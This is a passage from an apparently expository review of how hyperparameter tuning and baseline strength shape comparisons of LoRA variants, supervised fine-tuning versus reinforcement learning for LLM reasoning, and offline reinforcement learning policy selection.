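The same group then tuned the learning rate separately for each method. They compared plain LoRA with nine variants on four models of 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, using tasks in mathematics, code, commonsense questions and instruction following. They tried four learning rates per factor of ten, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, over a range wide enough to include every method's peak performance. To save compute, they varied batch size and rank for only some of the models, and ran only four of the nine variants on the two Llama models. The table gives the gap between the best and worst methods when each is at its peak.

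| Model and task | Methods, including LoRA | Best peak minus worst peak (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, mathematics | 10 | 0.84 |
| Gemma-3-1B, mathematics | 5 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 5 | 0.43 |
| Llama-2-7B, code | 5 | 1.75 |
| Llama-2-13B, mathematics | 5 | 1.81 |

These gaps are small compared with the published ones. On Qwen3, the best variant at its peak beat the next best by 0.02 points. Meng and colleagues reported that PiSSA beat LoRA by more than ten points, and the paper introducing LoFT, another variant in the comparison, reported a 40% improvement over DoRA on commonsense questions.

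Some small gaps remained between the methods. On Gemma, plain LoRA was last of the five, half a point behind the leader, although three runs of one configuration often differed by about that much. On Llama-2-13B, the largest gain over LoRA was 0.61 points, so most of the 1.81-point spread came from variants that did worse than LoRA. The order also changed with the rank. On Gemma, PiSSA trailed LoRA by up to 1.67 points at ranks of 32 and below, and led by 0.33 at rank 256. The largest gap at any rank was 2.15 points, on code at rank 4. Someone who always trains at one rank might therefore have a reason to prefer one variant, but none of them was better in general.

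Lee and colleagues point out one exception, LoRA-One, which also starts from the first gradient. The LoRA-One paper reported a gain of about 2% on Llama even after a thorough learning-rate sweep.

A second group, He, Ye and colleagues (2026), found much the same thing with different models and software in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*. They ran more than 3,000 experiments on 20 variants, training Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 mathematics examples at eight learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ and testing it on GSM8K. At 10⁻⁶, LoRA-GA led LoRA by more than eleven points, 64.06 to 52.82. LoRA peaked at 75.51 at 10⁻⁴, and the best result of any variant was 75.59, a difference of one question out of GSM8K's 1,319. LoRA-One, one of the 20 variants, did not repeat its earlier advantage, though its inventors had used an older Llama model.

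On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, one variant did stay ahead of LoRA. RaSA, which shares part of its small matrices between layers, peaked at 81.37, and LoRA at 79.66. This is the study's best evidence for a real improvement, but He and colleagues ran every configuration with one seed. They also reported each run's best test score from ten epochs, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate more. They tried only seven learning rates on this task. LoRA's best was 10⁻⁴ and the next value up was 5×10⁻⁴, so its true peak may lie between the two. A few more LoRA trials in that interval, and a few more seeds for both methods, would show whether the 1.7-point difference is real.

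Other settings that look harmless can also decide a comparison. LoRA-GA fell from 72.02 to 51.33 when He and colleagues switched on dropout, which randomly blanks part of the input during training, while most other methods hardly changed. They turned dropout off for all the main experiments. Here a shared default would have hurt the new method rather than the baseline. LoRA dropped from 72.71 to 65.28 when the batch size rose to 256, because the same data then gave it fewer update steps, while LoRA-GA still performed well.

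### Why the best learning rates differ

The reason that one learning rate cannot suit every method lies in how steeply the loss curves. Near its lowest point, the loss along any one direction looks roughly like a parabola, ½λx², where x is the distance from the bottom and λ is the curvature. The gradient is λx, so a training step with learning rate η moves the model from x to

$$x - \eta\lambda x = (1-\eta\lambda)\,x$$

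When the learning rate η is 1/λ, where λ is the curvature, one step lands exactly at the minimum. Above 2/λ, each step overshoots to a point further from the minimum than where it began, and training diverges. The most sharply curved direction limits the learning rate for the whole model, so a method with ten times the curvature should need a learning rate about ten times lower.

Lee and colleagues measured this largest curvature at the start of training on Qwen3. PiSSA's was about ten times LoRA's, and its best learning rate was ten times lower. Two variants that start from random values or from the least important components of the weights had about twice LoRA's curvature, and their best rates were 1.8 and 3.2 times lower. The relation is looser at the highest curvatures. LoRA-GA and OLoRA, which also builds its starting matrices from the original weights, had up to a hundred times LoRA's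 curvature, but their best rates were only about 18 times lower. Initial curvature can't explain the differences between variants that start from the same point as LoRA and change something else, because it is the same for all of them. It predicts the order of the best learning rates fairly well, but finding the actual values still requires a search.

Why should PiSSA start on a steeper slope? The theory in the study by He and colleagues gives a simple answer. If A and B are the two small matrices and G is the gradient that full fine-tuning would use, then one step of plain gradient descent changes their product by approximately

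$$-\eta\,\big(AA^{\top}G + GB^{\top}B\big)$$

apart from a constant factor. LoRA starts with B at zero, so the second term vanishes at first, while PiSSA's starting matrices make both terms large. The same learning rate therefore moves PiSSA further at each step. Real training uses an optimiser that rescales the gradients, so this formula gives the direction of the effect and not its exact size.

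An inherited learning rate often makes a new LoRA variant look good. Researchers adopted rates of around 10⁻⁵, which are common in full fine-tuning, but He and colleagues note that LoRA typically needs a rate 10 to 100 times higher. When the rate is too low for LoRA, any change that makes each step larger will look like an improvement, even if both methods use the same rate. Other variants look worse than LoRA at a low rate. HiRA, which multiplies its update by the original weights, scored 16.6 points below LoRA on GLUE at 10⁻⁵. He and colleagues found that variants like this needed rates about 10 to 1,000 times higher than LoRA for a similar score. Most of the original papers on these variants don't mention this requirement.

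### Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning

LoRA variants all do supervised fine-tuning, so the evidence so far comes from comparing versions of it with each other. Supervised fine-tuning is also the baseline for quite different methods, and its use there has had further problems.

Models are usually trained to reason through mathematics in two stages. First, in supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions written by a stronger model. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions, and a program rewards those with the right final answer. Since 2025 several groups have proposed doing both at once, for example by mixing the worked solutions into the model's own attempts, and have reported higher scores than two-stage training. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*,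 re-examined five of these mixed methods, all tested on the 7-billion-weight model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the same 46,000 problems. They found that the supervised baselines had been too weak, partly because of software bugs and partly because of hyperparameters.

The larger bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To fit a big batch into memory, training software splits it into small pieces, adds up their gradients, and updates the weights once. One option in DeepSpeed keeps the optimiser's data in ordinary memory instead of on the graphics processor. Since September 2024, this option had copied over only the first piece's gradient, so the model learned from a fraction of each batch. The smaller bug was in OpenRLHF, a training program that uses DeepSpeed. It averaged the loss within each piece and then averaged those averages, although the pieces contained different numbers of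 tokens. A token in a piece of 1,000 would count four times as much as one in a piece of 4,000.

The DeepSpeed bug did not touch the mixed methods themselves, which ran on other software, called verl. It lowered only the baselines.

To separate the causes, Limozin and colleagues trained the supervised baseline several times, using three seeds each time. The scores below are averages over five mathematics tests and one general knowledge test.

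| Supervised fine-tuning run | Average score |
|---|---|
| Better settings, OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 |
| Better settings, loss averaging fixed | 49.1 |
| Better settings, optimiser fixed | 53.4 |
| Better settings, both fixed | 54.0 |
| Better settings, verl | 53.8 |
| Settings from the SRFT paper, verl | 48.3 |

The bugs lowered the score by 5.7 points, nearly all of it because of the optimiser. The last row instead uses the supervised baseline settings from the work that introduced SRFT, one of the mixed methods: a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁶ and a batch size of 128. The other rows use 5×10⁻⁵ and 64. With LoRA, larger batches need higher learning rates, so if full fine-tuning behaves similarly, both SRFT settings were off. Changing them raised the score by 5.5 points, about as much as fixing the bugs. Both faults lead to a score of 48.3 by coincidence. They come from separate experiments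 and were not combined in this comparison, so adding the two losses together would be wrong.

SRFT scores 55.9 on these six tests. It leads the supervised baseline by 7.6 points when the baseline uses the SRFT settings and by 2.1 when it uses the better ones. The SRFT paper reported a lead of 6.2 points, with its supervised baseline at 49.7. The baseline's settings account for about two thirds of that published lead and 72% of the 7.6-point lead.

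A weak baseline can also spread to later comparisons. The supervised scores for Prefix-RFT, another of the five, were copied from the paper on LUFFY, an earlier mixed method whose baseline had both bugs. Limozin and colleagues list seven methods whose supervised fine-tuning baselines followed LUFFY's set-up. They couldn't confirm the fault for two of the five, because ReLIFT's exact configuration had not been released and HPT's had not been described in detail.

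With a sound supervised stage, the two-stage recipe outperformed all the mixed methods on mathematics, but not on tests of science and general knowledge.

| Method | Mathematics (6 tests) | Science and general knowledge (3 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| Then 50 steps of reinforcement learning | 55.6 | 59.2 |
| Then 500 steps of reinforcement learning | 57.0 | 59.9 |
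| SRFT, as published | 53.2 | 62.5 |
| HPT, as published | 52.7 | 59.0 |
| Prefix-RFT, as published | 51.8 | 58.4 |
| LUFFY, as published | 50.1 | 57.8 |
| LUFFY, rerun | 46.3 | 58.0 |
| ReLIFT, rerun | 48.8 | 56.2 |

SRFT still leads by 2.6 points on the three tests outside mathematics. Most of that lead comes from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where SRFT scored 46.4 and the two-stage recipe 40.6. This version of GPQA has only 198 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the SRFT score is a published figure with no reported spread. The lead may be real, but it is not well established. Even after the repairs, supervised fine-tuning alone was the weakest method outside mathematics by a wide margin. It scored 24.6 on GPQA, about what guessing among four answers would give.

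### Whether the rivals were now the under-tuned side

A re-evaluation can repeat the mistake it corrects by giving competing methods inherited settings and a single trial, as earlier comparisons did with supervised fine-tuning. Limozin and colleagues reran two of the mixed methods, LUFFY and ReLIFT, in a recent version of verl. They used the original hyperparameters and one seed each, while their own pipeline got three seeds. LUFFY came out 3.8 points below its published mathematics score, and ReLIFT about 2 points below on the five mathematics tests that have a published score. Limozin and colleagues argue that one seed is enough because the gaps are much larger than the differences between seeds in their own baselines. That addresses chance, but hyperparameters that worked in one version of the software may not be the best ones in another, especially as the rerun also corrected the loss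 averaging in both methods.

The main claim doesn't depend on these reruns, because the 3.8-point lead on mathematics is over SRFT's published score, and LUFFY's published score is lower still. The two-stage recipe didn't have a full sweep either. Limozin and colleagues call their better supervised settings tuned, but they took them from the LUFFY and ReLIFT papers and report no search of their own, so a full sweep might raise the supervised baseline further.

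The mixed methods train for 500 steps of reinforcement learning or its equivalent, and the two-stage recipe adds those 500 steps to three epochs of supervised training. By Limozin and colleagues' compute formula, the full recipe takes about 14×10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, roughly twice as many as LUFFY. Their 50-step version is the fairer comparison. It takes 3.6×10¹⁹ operations, against 6.7×10¹⁹ for LUFFY and 8.8×10¹⁹ for ReLIFT, and still scores 55.6 on mathematics, higher than every mixed method. However, they raised the learning rate of this version's reinforcement learning stage from 10⁻⁶ to 5×10⁻⁶ but made no such adjustment for the mixed methods.

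The results on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, are harder to interpret. The two-stage recipe scored 43.7 and the best mixed method 21.5. Llama was trained on much less mathematics than Qwen2.5-Math, so at the start it rarely solves a problem and reinforcement learning has almost no rewards to learn from. The supervised stage fixes that before reinforcement learning begins. A large gap is therefore expected, but 22 points also suggests that the mixed methods used settings or training lengths that don't suit Llama. Three of the five scores come from the original papers, which used a simpler prompt. Limozin and colleagues accept that the mixed methods might catch up with enough steps, and that a mixed stage might still help after a proper supervised one. Their experiments do undermine the published comparisons, because the baselines in those were wrong.

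### Where reinforcement learning keeps a lead

Reinforcement learning still added a good deal to the repaired supervised baseline, 4.8 points on mathematics and 7.5 outside it, over three independent runs. It also benefited from the repair, since training that began from the correct supervised model started with higher rewards and ended with a higher score. (The supervised learning rate can affect later preference training too.)

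Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on models that answer mathematics questions about images. They trained both on data from the same sources and used two reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and its successor DAPO. On the weakest of four models, supervised fine-tuning averaged 33.0 over four tests, GRPO 31.4 and DAPO 31.0. On the strongest, the order reversed, with DAPO at 56.0, GRPO at 54.2 and supervised fine-tuning at 53.6. Yu and colleagues think this happens because a strong model produces a mixture of right and wrong answers for reinforcement learning to compare, while a weak model gets nearly everything wrong.

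That explanation fits what happened to the mixed methods on Llama. But Yu and colleagues trained every supervised model at one setting, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a batch size of 128 and three epochs. DAPO leads by 2.4 points on the strongest model, less than half of what the supervised baseline gained from a better learning rate, batch size and schedule in the SRFT case. DAPO also had a single setting, so a sweep might improve it too. The experiment compares two defaults, and DAPO's lead could persist or disappear if both were tuned.

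A supervised fine-tuning baseline can be weak because of its training data as well as its hyperparameters. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, examined the common belief that supervised fine-tuning memorises while reinforcement learning generalises. One of their tasks was Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". When they replaced the commands with numbers after training, supervised models soon failed almost completely, because the training instructions had never varied and the models had learned to ignore them. Training with random words for the four commands largely fixed this. With varied instructions and worked reasoning in the examples, supervised fine-tuning matched or beat the reinforcement learning baselines on their tasks. The worked reasoning came from a model they had first trained with reinforcement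 learning, though, so the compute for that training belongs in the supervised method's budget.

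## Offline reinforcement learning and undeclared tuning in the live environment

A researcher who tunes supervised fine-tuning can score every configuration on questions held out from training, but offline reinforcement learning has no equally simple check. The trained model, called a policy, may choose actions that don't appear in the recorded data, so the data don't include the rewards those actions would have earned. The direct way to measure those rewards is to run the policy in its environment, which might be a robot, a hospital or a simulator. But the main reason for learning from recorded data is that running untested policies can be expensive or dangerous.

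Most offline reinforcement learning papers still run their trained policies in the live environment before reporting results. In *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?*, Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) describe the usual practice as training many configurations on the fixed data, trying the resulting policies in the environment, and reporting the best. One of their examples is conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the estimated value of actions outside the data. Its inventors built it on algorithms already tuned for the same environments, then chose its step size by running the trained policies there. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a study of when to hold buses at stops, at first followed the same practice, which it described as common, then switched to a method that chooses from historical data alone.

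The tuning budget is therefore also a budget of live evaluations. Each trial requires a training run and one or more episodes in the environment, where an episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish. A group that reports the best of 30 configurations has used the environment at least 30 times to get its "offline" result. Papers often omit the number of live evaluations, so a reader can't tell how much of a method's lead would remain on a real robot, where each attempt takes time and may break something.

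### How the ranking changes with the number of live evaluations

In *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2022) proposed that researchers report the expected best score for a range of budgets for running policies in the live environment, assuming that the practitioner picks the policies at random. Researchers can estimate this score for every budget smaller than a finished sweep from that sweep alone, using an estimator that Dodge and colleagues had developed for language processing.

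Kurenkov and Kolesnikov applied it to another group's published scores for simulated robots. The table shows the expected reward on Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to hop forwards. Behaviour cloning only imitates the recorded actions, and the other five are offline reinforcement learning methods.

| Method | Number of configurations | 1 live evaluation | 3 | 4 | 8 | All configurations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
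| Behaviour cloning | 3 | 1794 | 2179 | – | – | 2179 |
| CQL | 30 | 1773 | 2072 | 2161 | 2391 | 2832 |
| PLAS | 15 | 1475 | 1996 | 2096 | 2316 | 2507 |
| BCQ | 12 | 1325 | 1742 | 1826 | 1986 | 2062 |
| CRR | 12 | 1013 | 1477 | 1545 | 1636 | 1668 |
| BREMEN | 12 | 883 | 1318 | 1439 | 1691 | 1795 |

A paper reporting only the best scores would show CQL beating behaviour cloning by 653 points, but CQL had ten times as many configurations. With three live evaluations each, behaviour cloning leads by 107 points, and CQL needs more than four to overtake it. The order of CRR and BREMEN also reverses between four and eight evaluations. Behaviour cloning's lead at a single evaluation is only 21 points, which is too small to mean much. It had only three configurations, and how much a longer sweep would have improved its score is unknown.

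To remove that inequality, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov ran their own experiments on simulated building energy, stock trading and industrial control, with equal search budgets for behaviour cloning, CQL and TD3+BC. Behaviour cloning was again competitive when few live evaluations were available. This is awkward for offline reinforcement learning, because many papers on new methods claim to beat behaviour cloning, and those methods were meant for settings where live evaluations are limited.

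Their budget counts policies, though, and assumes that one run of a policy reveals how good it is. In their own experiments, each configuration's score was an average over 100 episodes and three seeds, so a budget of one policy meant at least 100 live episodes. They also warn that an expected best score ignores the harm that the other policies do during testing, which limits its use in areas such as driving and health care.

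### A protocol that counts live episodes

In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) argue that results are hard to compare partly because "offline" can mean different amounts of contact with the environment. They distinguish four settings.

| Setting | Policies trained offline | Live runs before deployment | Changes after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | One | None | None |
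| Selection before deployment | Several | A limited number, to choose one policy | None |
| Selection after deployment | Several | None | Switching between the policies |
| Offline-to-online | One | A limited number | Further training on new data |

Many papers effectively use selection before deployment, without stating the number of live runs. Jackson and colleagues designed their protocol for this setting. They define a method as an algorithm together with a fixed range for each hyperparameter, and the ranges must stay the same for every dataset. Otherwise a group can narrow the range around a good value for each task, which amounts to proposing a different method each time. Teja S and colleagues made a similar demand of optimisers. The protocol then works as follows:

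1. Draw 20 configurations at random from the method's ranges and train a policy with each.
2. Run every policy for a large number of episodes and store the score of each episode. A policy's average over all of them serves as its true score.
3. Pick eight of the 20 policies at random, to stand for the sweep of one practitioner.
4. Let a bandit algorithm divide a limited number of episodes among the eight. The bandit tries each policy once and after that runs whichever has the highest average so far plus a bonus, which is larger for policies with fewer tries. Each try (a "pull") draws a single stored episode score.
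5. After each pull, find the policy that the bandit currently rates highest and record its true score.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for 500 rounds and average the results.

The outcome is a curve of true score against the number of live episodes. Step 5 records the chosen policy's true score rather than the score that led to its selection, so a lucky episode can cause the bandit to choose a worse policy but cannot inflate the published result. The researchers still need a simulator and many episodes to draw the curve, but the horizontal axis shows only the episodes that a practitioner would have to run.

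Jackson and colleagues tested ten existing algorithms on nine datasets from D4RL, a standard collection of recorded control tasks. Three datasets are from simulated walking and running robots, three from a robotic hand turning a pen, and the others from a kitchen and two mazes. No algorithm did well on all nine. ReBRAC, which keeps its policy close to the recorded actions, was best for at least one episode count on five datasets, and IQL, which avoids estimating the value of unrecorded actions, was best for at least one episode count on four.

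None of the three algorithms that learn a model of the environment and train inside it ranked above sixth or beat behaviour cloning on any of the six datasets outside the walking and running tasks. Their inventors had tested them only on walking and running. Jackson and colleagues took each algorithm's hyperparameter ranges from its original paper, so any live tuning that shaped those ranges carried over into the new comparison. The protocol counts the live runs used to choose settings within a range, but it can't count those used to set the range.

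### Why more evaluation can make the choice worse

On some datasets the curve dips, so a few more live episodes lead to a worse choice. Jackson and colleagues traced one dip to what they call distractor policies. Among the ReBRAC policies trained on one Hopper dataset, some scored lower on average than the good policies but had a higher-scoring best episode.

A made-up example shows how this causes a dip. Suppose that seven of the eight policies score 90 in every episode, and the eighth scores 100 half the time and 40 otherwise, for an average of 70. After one episode, the bandit has tried one policy at random, and the average true score of its choice is 87.5. After eight episodes, it has tried each policy once. Half the time, the erratic policy has scored 100 and looks best, so the average true score of the bandit's choice falls to 80. The choice improves again as later episodes include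 the erratic policy's low scores.

This is selection bias from noisy evaluation, and it grows with the number of candidates. When Jackson and colleagues gave the bandit more policies to choose from, the dip got deeper. A practitioner with few live episodes should therefore test fewer policies, even if training more required no extra resources.

Jackson and colleagues also used the protocol to test two new algorithms of their own. TD3-AWR replaces ReBRAC's method of staying close to the data with IQL's, which imitates a recorded action more strongly if it turned out better than expected. TD3-AWR's curve was entirely above ReBRAC's on six of the nine datasets and entirely below it on one, and it was entirely above IQL's on seven. MoBRAC, which trains ReBRAC in a learned model of the environment, beat the other model-based methods on six datasets and tied with one of them on three.

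The fixed ranges and stated budgets make this better evidence than most groups offer for their own methods, but it is not an independent test. Jackson and colleagues combined ReBRAC and IQL because those two had done best on the nine datasets, then tested the combination on the same nine. Some of TD3-AWR's lead may come from that choice, and measuring how much would require tests on other datasets.

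### Equal sweeps on 114 datasets

Omi, Bae and colleagues published the largest tuned comparison in offline reinforcement learning, *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, in September 2026. They trained 162,864 policies, about 24 times as many as the largest earlier study they list, using nearly a million GPU hours. They compared ten algorithms on 114 datasets, with up to 200 trials for each pairing of algorithm and dataset. Half of the datasets are for continuous-control tasks, such as robots and mazes, and half are for Atari games. Five of the algorithms ran on every dataset and the other five only on continuous control.

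Every score was scaled so that 0 matches a policy acting at random and 1 matches the average score of the recorded episodes. Each algorithm was summarised by its interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of its scores across datasets, and its optimality gap, which is the average shortfall of its scores below 1.

Omi and colleagues ran the original code for five offline reinforcement learning algorithms with the recommended settings and compared the results with their own tuned versions on 49 datasets. On both summary measures, IQL scored below BCQ with the recommended settings and above it after tuning. The tuned versions used different software, which could explain part of the reversal, though for CQL the original code and the tuned version gave similar scores.

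Omi and colleagues recommend 25 to 50 trials for such a comparison as a practical compromise. On continuous control, most of the improvement in the best score came in the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. A sweep can therefore find good policies for every algorithm and still put the algorithms in the wrong order. On Atari, the ranking was fairly stable after 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept rising. The study judged stability by agreement with the ranking after the full sweep of 200 trials, and that agreement has to become perfect by the last trial. Its data therefore can't show whether the continuous-control ranking would have changed again beyond 200 trials.

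They also compared the effects of configuration and seed. Scores varied more across configurations than across seeds in 92% of 731 pairings of algorithm and dataset, or 83% without outliers. Repeating one configuration with many seeds is therefore a poor substitute for trying others. But the percentage doesn't show how much more configurations matter, because each configuration in the sweep ran once and the spread across configurations already includes chance variation. In the notation used earlier, the comparison is roughly between √(σc² + σs²) and σs, and the first is larger whenever the configuration matters at all.

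Among the top quarter of configurations, the two spreads were about the same size. The differences between these good configurations may therefore be mostly luck, and the highest score among them is a poor guide to which is best. So Omi and colleagues scored each algorithm by the average of its top quarter of configurations instead of its single best run. On continuous control, the resulting rankings agreed closely with rankings from policies retrained on new seeds. The measure favours an algorithm with many good settings over one with a single excellent setting, which suits a reader with little time for tuning.

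Behaviour cloning ranked far higher than it usually does in published tables. The best method on Atari was a filtered version that discards the lowest-scoring recorded episodes and imitates the rest, with the cut-off as a hyperparameter.

| Method on Atari | Interquartile mean (higher is better) | Optimality gap (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered behaviour cloning | 0.986 | 0.184 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.953 | 0.200 |
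| CQL | 0.911 | 0.230 |
| Decision Transformer | 0.840 | 0.249 |
| BCQ | 0.052 | 0.825 |

The first two rows are too close to separate, since the uncertainty on each mean is about 0.1. The data also suit imitation, because a single expert policy produced all the records for each game. On continuous control, ACT did best overall. It is another imitation method, which predicts short sequences of actions instead of one at a time. Simple cloning did poorly in a set of mazes that a four-legged robot has to cross, where filtered behaviour cloning had an interquartile mean of 0.25, against 0.57 for IQL and 0.88 for ACT.

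The winner also depended on which datasets were averaged. Omi and colleagues drew random subsets of the 57 continuous-control datasets and found that ACT lost first place on both measures in about a quarter of the subsets with ten datasets and 15% of those with twenty. BCQ led on one group of mazes, Decision Transformer on the robotic hand, and IQL on data recorded from reinforcement learning agents.

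Each algorithm usually had one to three hyperparameters that mattered most, but these varied. On Atari, the learning rate mattered most for every algorithm. On continuous control, the discount on future rewards mattered most for BCQ, and the strength of the pull towards recorded actions mattered most for ReBRAC. Sweeping only the learning rate would therefore have handicapped both of these, while appearing to treat all the methods alike. Omi and colleagues also checked whether their ranges were too narrow by counting how often the best trials lay near an edge of a range, and on the whole these did so no more often than other trials. The largest excess, 4.8 percentage points, was for CQL, which also came last on continuous control, so a wider range might have helped it a little.

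In JumpStart, Omi and colleagues also selected each algorithm's best configurations by live evaluation, scoring every policy over 100 episodes in the environment, or about 16 million episodes in total. Even the recommended 25 to 50 trials would take 2,500 to 5,000 live episodes per algorithm and dataset. They disclose the live selection, and note that live evaluation is less clearly the main bottleneck for modern policies, which may have billions of weights. Their rankings are good evidence for someone with a simulator, but someone who can run only ten episodes on a real machine may find a different algorithm better.

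### Choosing from the records alone

Researchers can avoid live runs on the task of interest by tuning on other tasks. For each algorithm, Omi and colleagues took the top 10% of trials on a set of training environments and used the median value of each hyperparameter as a new default. They then tested these defaults on 25 held-out environments. The interquartile mean was 0.47 with the existing software defaults, 0.70 with the new ones and 0.93 with full tuning on each task, so the new defaults gave half of the benefit of full tuning.

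Another way is to estimate from the records how well each policy would do. The standard tool is fitted Q evaluation. It trains a new network Q(s, a) to predict the total reward that a given policy π would collect after taking action a in situation s. For every recorded step, in which action a in situation s earned a reward r and led to situation s′, training moves the prediction towards a target:

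$$Q(s,a) \;\rightarrow\; r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \pi(s')\big)$$

Here π(s′) is the action the policy would choose next, and γ, a number just below 1, discounts later rewards. The policy stays fixed while the predictions improve. At the end, the average of Q(s, π(s)) over the starting situations in the records is an estimate of the policy's score.

In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) tested this on ten simulated tasks. For each task they trained 256 policies using behaviour cloning; CRR, which imitates recorded actions but prefers those with high estimated value; and D4PG, which chooses the actions it estimates to have the highest value. They then ran every policy live for 100 episodes to measure its actual score.

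The estimates the algorithms produced during training were too high on every task. On the simulated humanoid tasks, D4PG appeared to be the best method but was actually the worst. D4PG is not constrained to stay close to the recorded actions, so it suffers most from the optimizer's curse. Fitted Q evaluation, which makes new estimates from scratch, reduced the problem. The rank correlation between estimated and actual scores was above 0.9 on most tasks for behaviour cloning and CRR, but it remained low for D4PG on the humanoid tasks.

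Choosing hyperparameters from logged data alone can change which algorithm looks best. A method that stays close to the logged data is easier to evaluate from that data, so it benefits more from the same sweep. CRR might lose to a method that departs further from the data when both have unlimited live tuning, but win when neither has any. The second comparison is the relevant one for a practitioner who can't run live tests.

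Later work has been less encouraging about choosing policies offline. Liu and colleagues trained 90 CQL policies on Atari data that was not unusually difficult, varying the length of training and the strength of the penalty on unrecorded actions, and found that fitted Q evaluation ranked the policies poorly. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov compared several offline selection methods and found that random selection was often competitive when only a few policies could be run live, and was sometimes the best.

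Liu and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, choosing the best policy is as hard as measuring how good a policy is. A selector that needed little data could also measure a policy with little data. One could add an opening choice to the task, between a fixed reward and letting the policy play, and raise or lower the reward according to the selector's choice until the two options were equal. The reward would then equal the policy's value. In the worst case, the number of recorded episodes needed grows as A^(H−1), where A is the number of possible actions and H the number of steps. With four actions and twenty steps, that is about 275 billion. Useful selection therefore depends on favourable conditions, above all records that cover what the candidate policies would do.

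### Tuning the evaluator

Fitted Q evaluation has hyperparameters of its own, such as the network size and learning rate, and Paine and colleagues left open how to choose them. Different settings give different estimates for the same policy. Choosing between them by prediction error on held-out records, the obvious check, can favour a wrong estimate.

Suppose the first step of a task leads to A or B with equal probability and gives no reward, and the second step gives a reward of 10 from A and 0 from B. With no discounting, the correct values are 5 at the start, 10 at A and 0 at B. These values still have an error of 5 at the first step, because the next value is always 10 or 0, so their squared error is 25 per episode. If an estimate keeps the start at 5 but wrongly puts A at 7.5 and B at 2.5, the error is 2.5 at each of the two steps. The squared errors then sum to 12.5 per episode, so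 the wrong estimate looks twice as good as the correct values.

A method from October 2026 by van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, avoids this trap by comparing the candidate estimates in pairs. To test candidate Qᵢ against a rival Qⱼ, they average the following product over held-out records:

$$\big[Q_i(s,a) - Q_j(s,a)\big]\cdot\big[Q_i(s,a) - r - \gamma\,Q_i(s',\pi(s'))\big]$$

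If Qᵢ is correct, the second bracket averages to zero for every situation and action, so the product also averages to zero against any rival. Positive and negative errors cancel here, whereas squaring them would count chance variation against the estimate. In the example, the correct estimate gets 0 against the wrong one, and the wrong one gets 6.25 per episode against the correct one. Van der Laan and colleagues subtract a penalty that allows for none of the candidates being exactly right, then choose the candidate whose largest result against any rival is smallest.

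In tests on Hopper and the DeepOPE benchmark, their method was competitive with the LSTD-Tournament, an earlier pairwise method from *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025), and was often more accurate on Hopper. This is progress on choosing the evaluator, but the method still needs records that cover the policy's behaviour. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots and other machines, only one family of estimators consistently gave a positive rank correlation on the robot mazes in D4RL. These estimators reweight recorded outcomes by how likely the new policy is to behave the same way.

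Even a high rank correlation does not guarantee a good choice of policy. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (November 2026), on testing policies inside learned simulators, points out that selection uses only the top of the ranking. If a bad policy's estimate is inflated enough to rank first, that policy is selected, even if the other estimates are ordered correctly. A simulator that undervalues every policy by the same amount, however, can have a large error and still rank them perfectly.

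A few live runs remain the safest final check. Paine and colleagues suggest using the estimates to draw up a shortlist and running only the policies on it. With five live runs per algorithm, the best shortlisted policy from behaviour cloning or CRR was often almost as good as the best of all the policies that algorithm had produced (64 for behaviour cloning and 128 for CRR). Live episodes can also serve as training data, and more recent work studies how to divide them between finding the best candidate and improving it. *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines this trade-off for a fixed number of interactions, and *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines it with candidates from a range of algorithms and configurations. Both treat live evaluation as something to minimise, but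 their comparisons would still need to state how the researchers tuned the selection procedure itself.

### The missing comparison on language models

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of offline reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on language models in which both had a proper hyperparameter sweep. The nearest study is *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They trained models on mathematics and instruction following with DPO and the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO, and varied whether the training answers were fixed, refreshed periodically or always new. The versions with refreshed or new answers performed about equally well, and all clearly beat the offline methods. They also analysed how to choose the hyperparameters, but their experiments tested the value of new data, not whether an offline reinforcement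 learning method makes better use of fixed data than tuned supervised fine-tuning does.

The JumpStart results suggest that such a comparison should include supervised fine-tuning on filtered data as a baseline. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) has a model write several answers to each question, discards those that a checker marks wrong, and does supervised fine-tuning on the rest. The paper classes this procedure as a form of offline reinforcement learning, and the procedure closely resembles the filtered behaviour cloning that led on Atari. If a more elaborate method beats only supervised fine-tuning on unfiltered data, its advantage may come from the filtering.

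Selection would be easier for language models than for robots, at least in mathematics, where an episode is a single written answer and a program can grade thousands of them quickly. Live evaluation then amounts to scoring the model on held-out questions. It is harder when people have to judge whole conversations, or when the model acts in software that other people are using. Comparisons in those settings should state their budget of live episodes, as comparisons with robots should.

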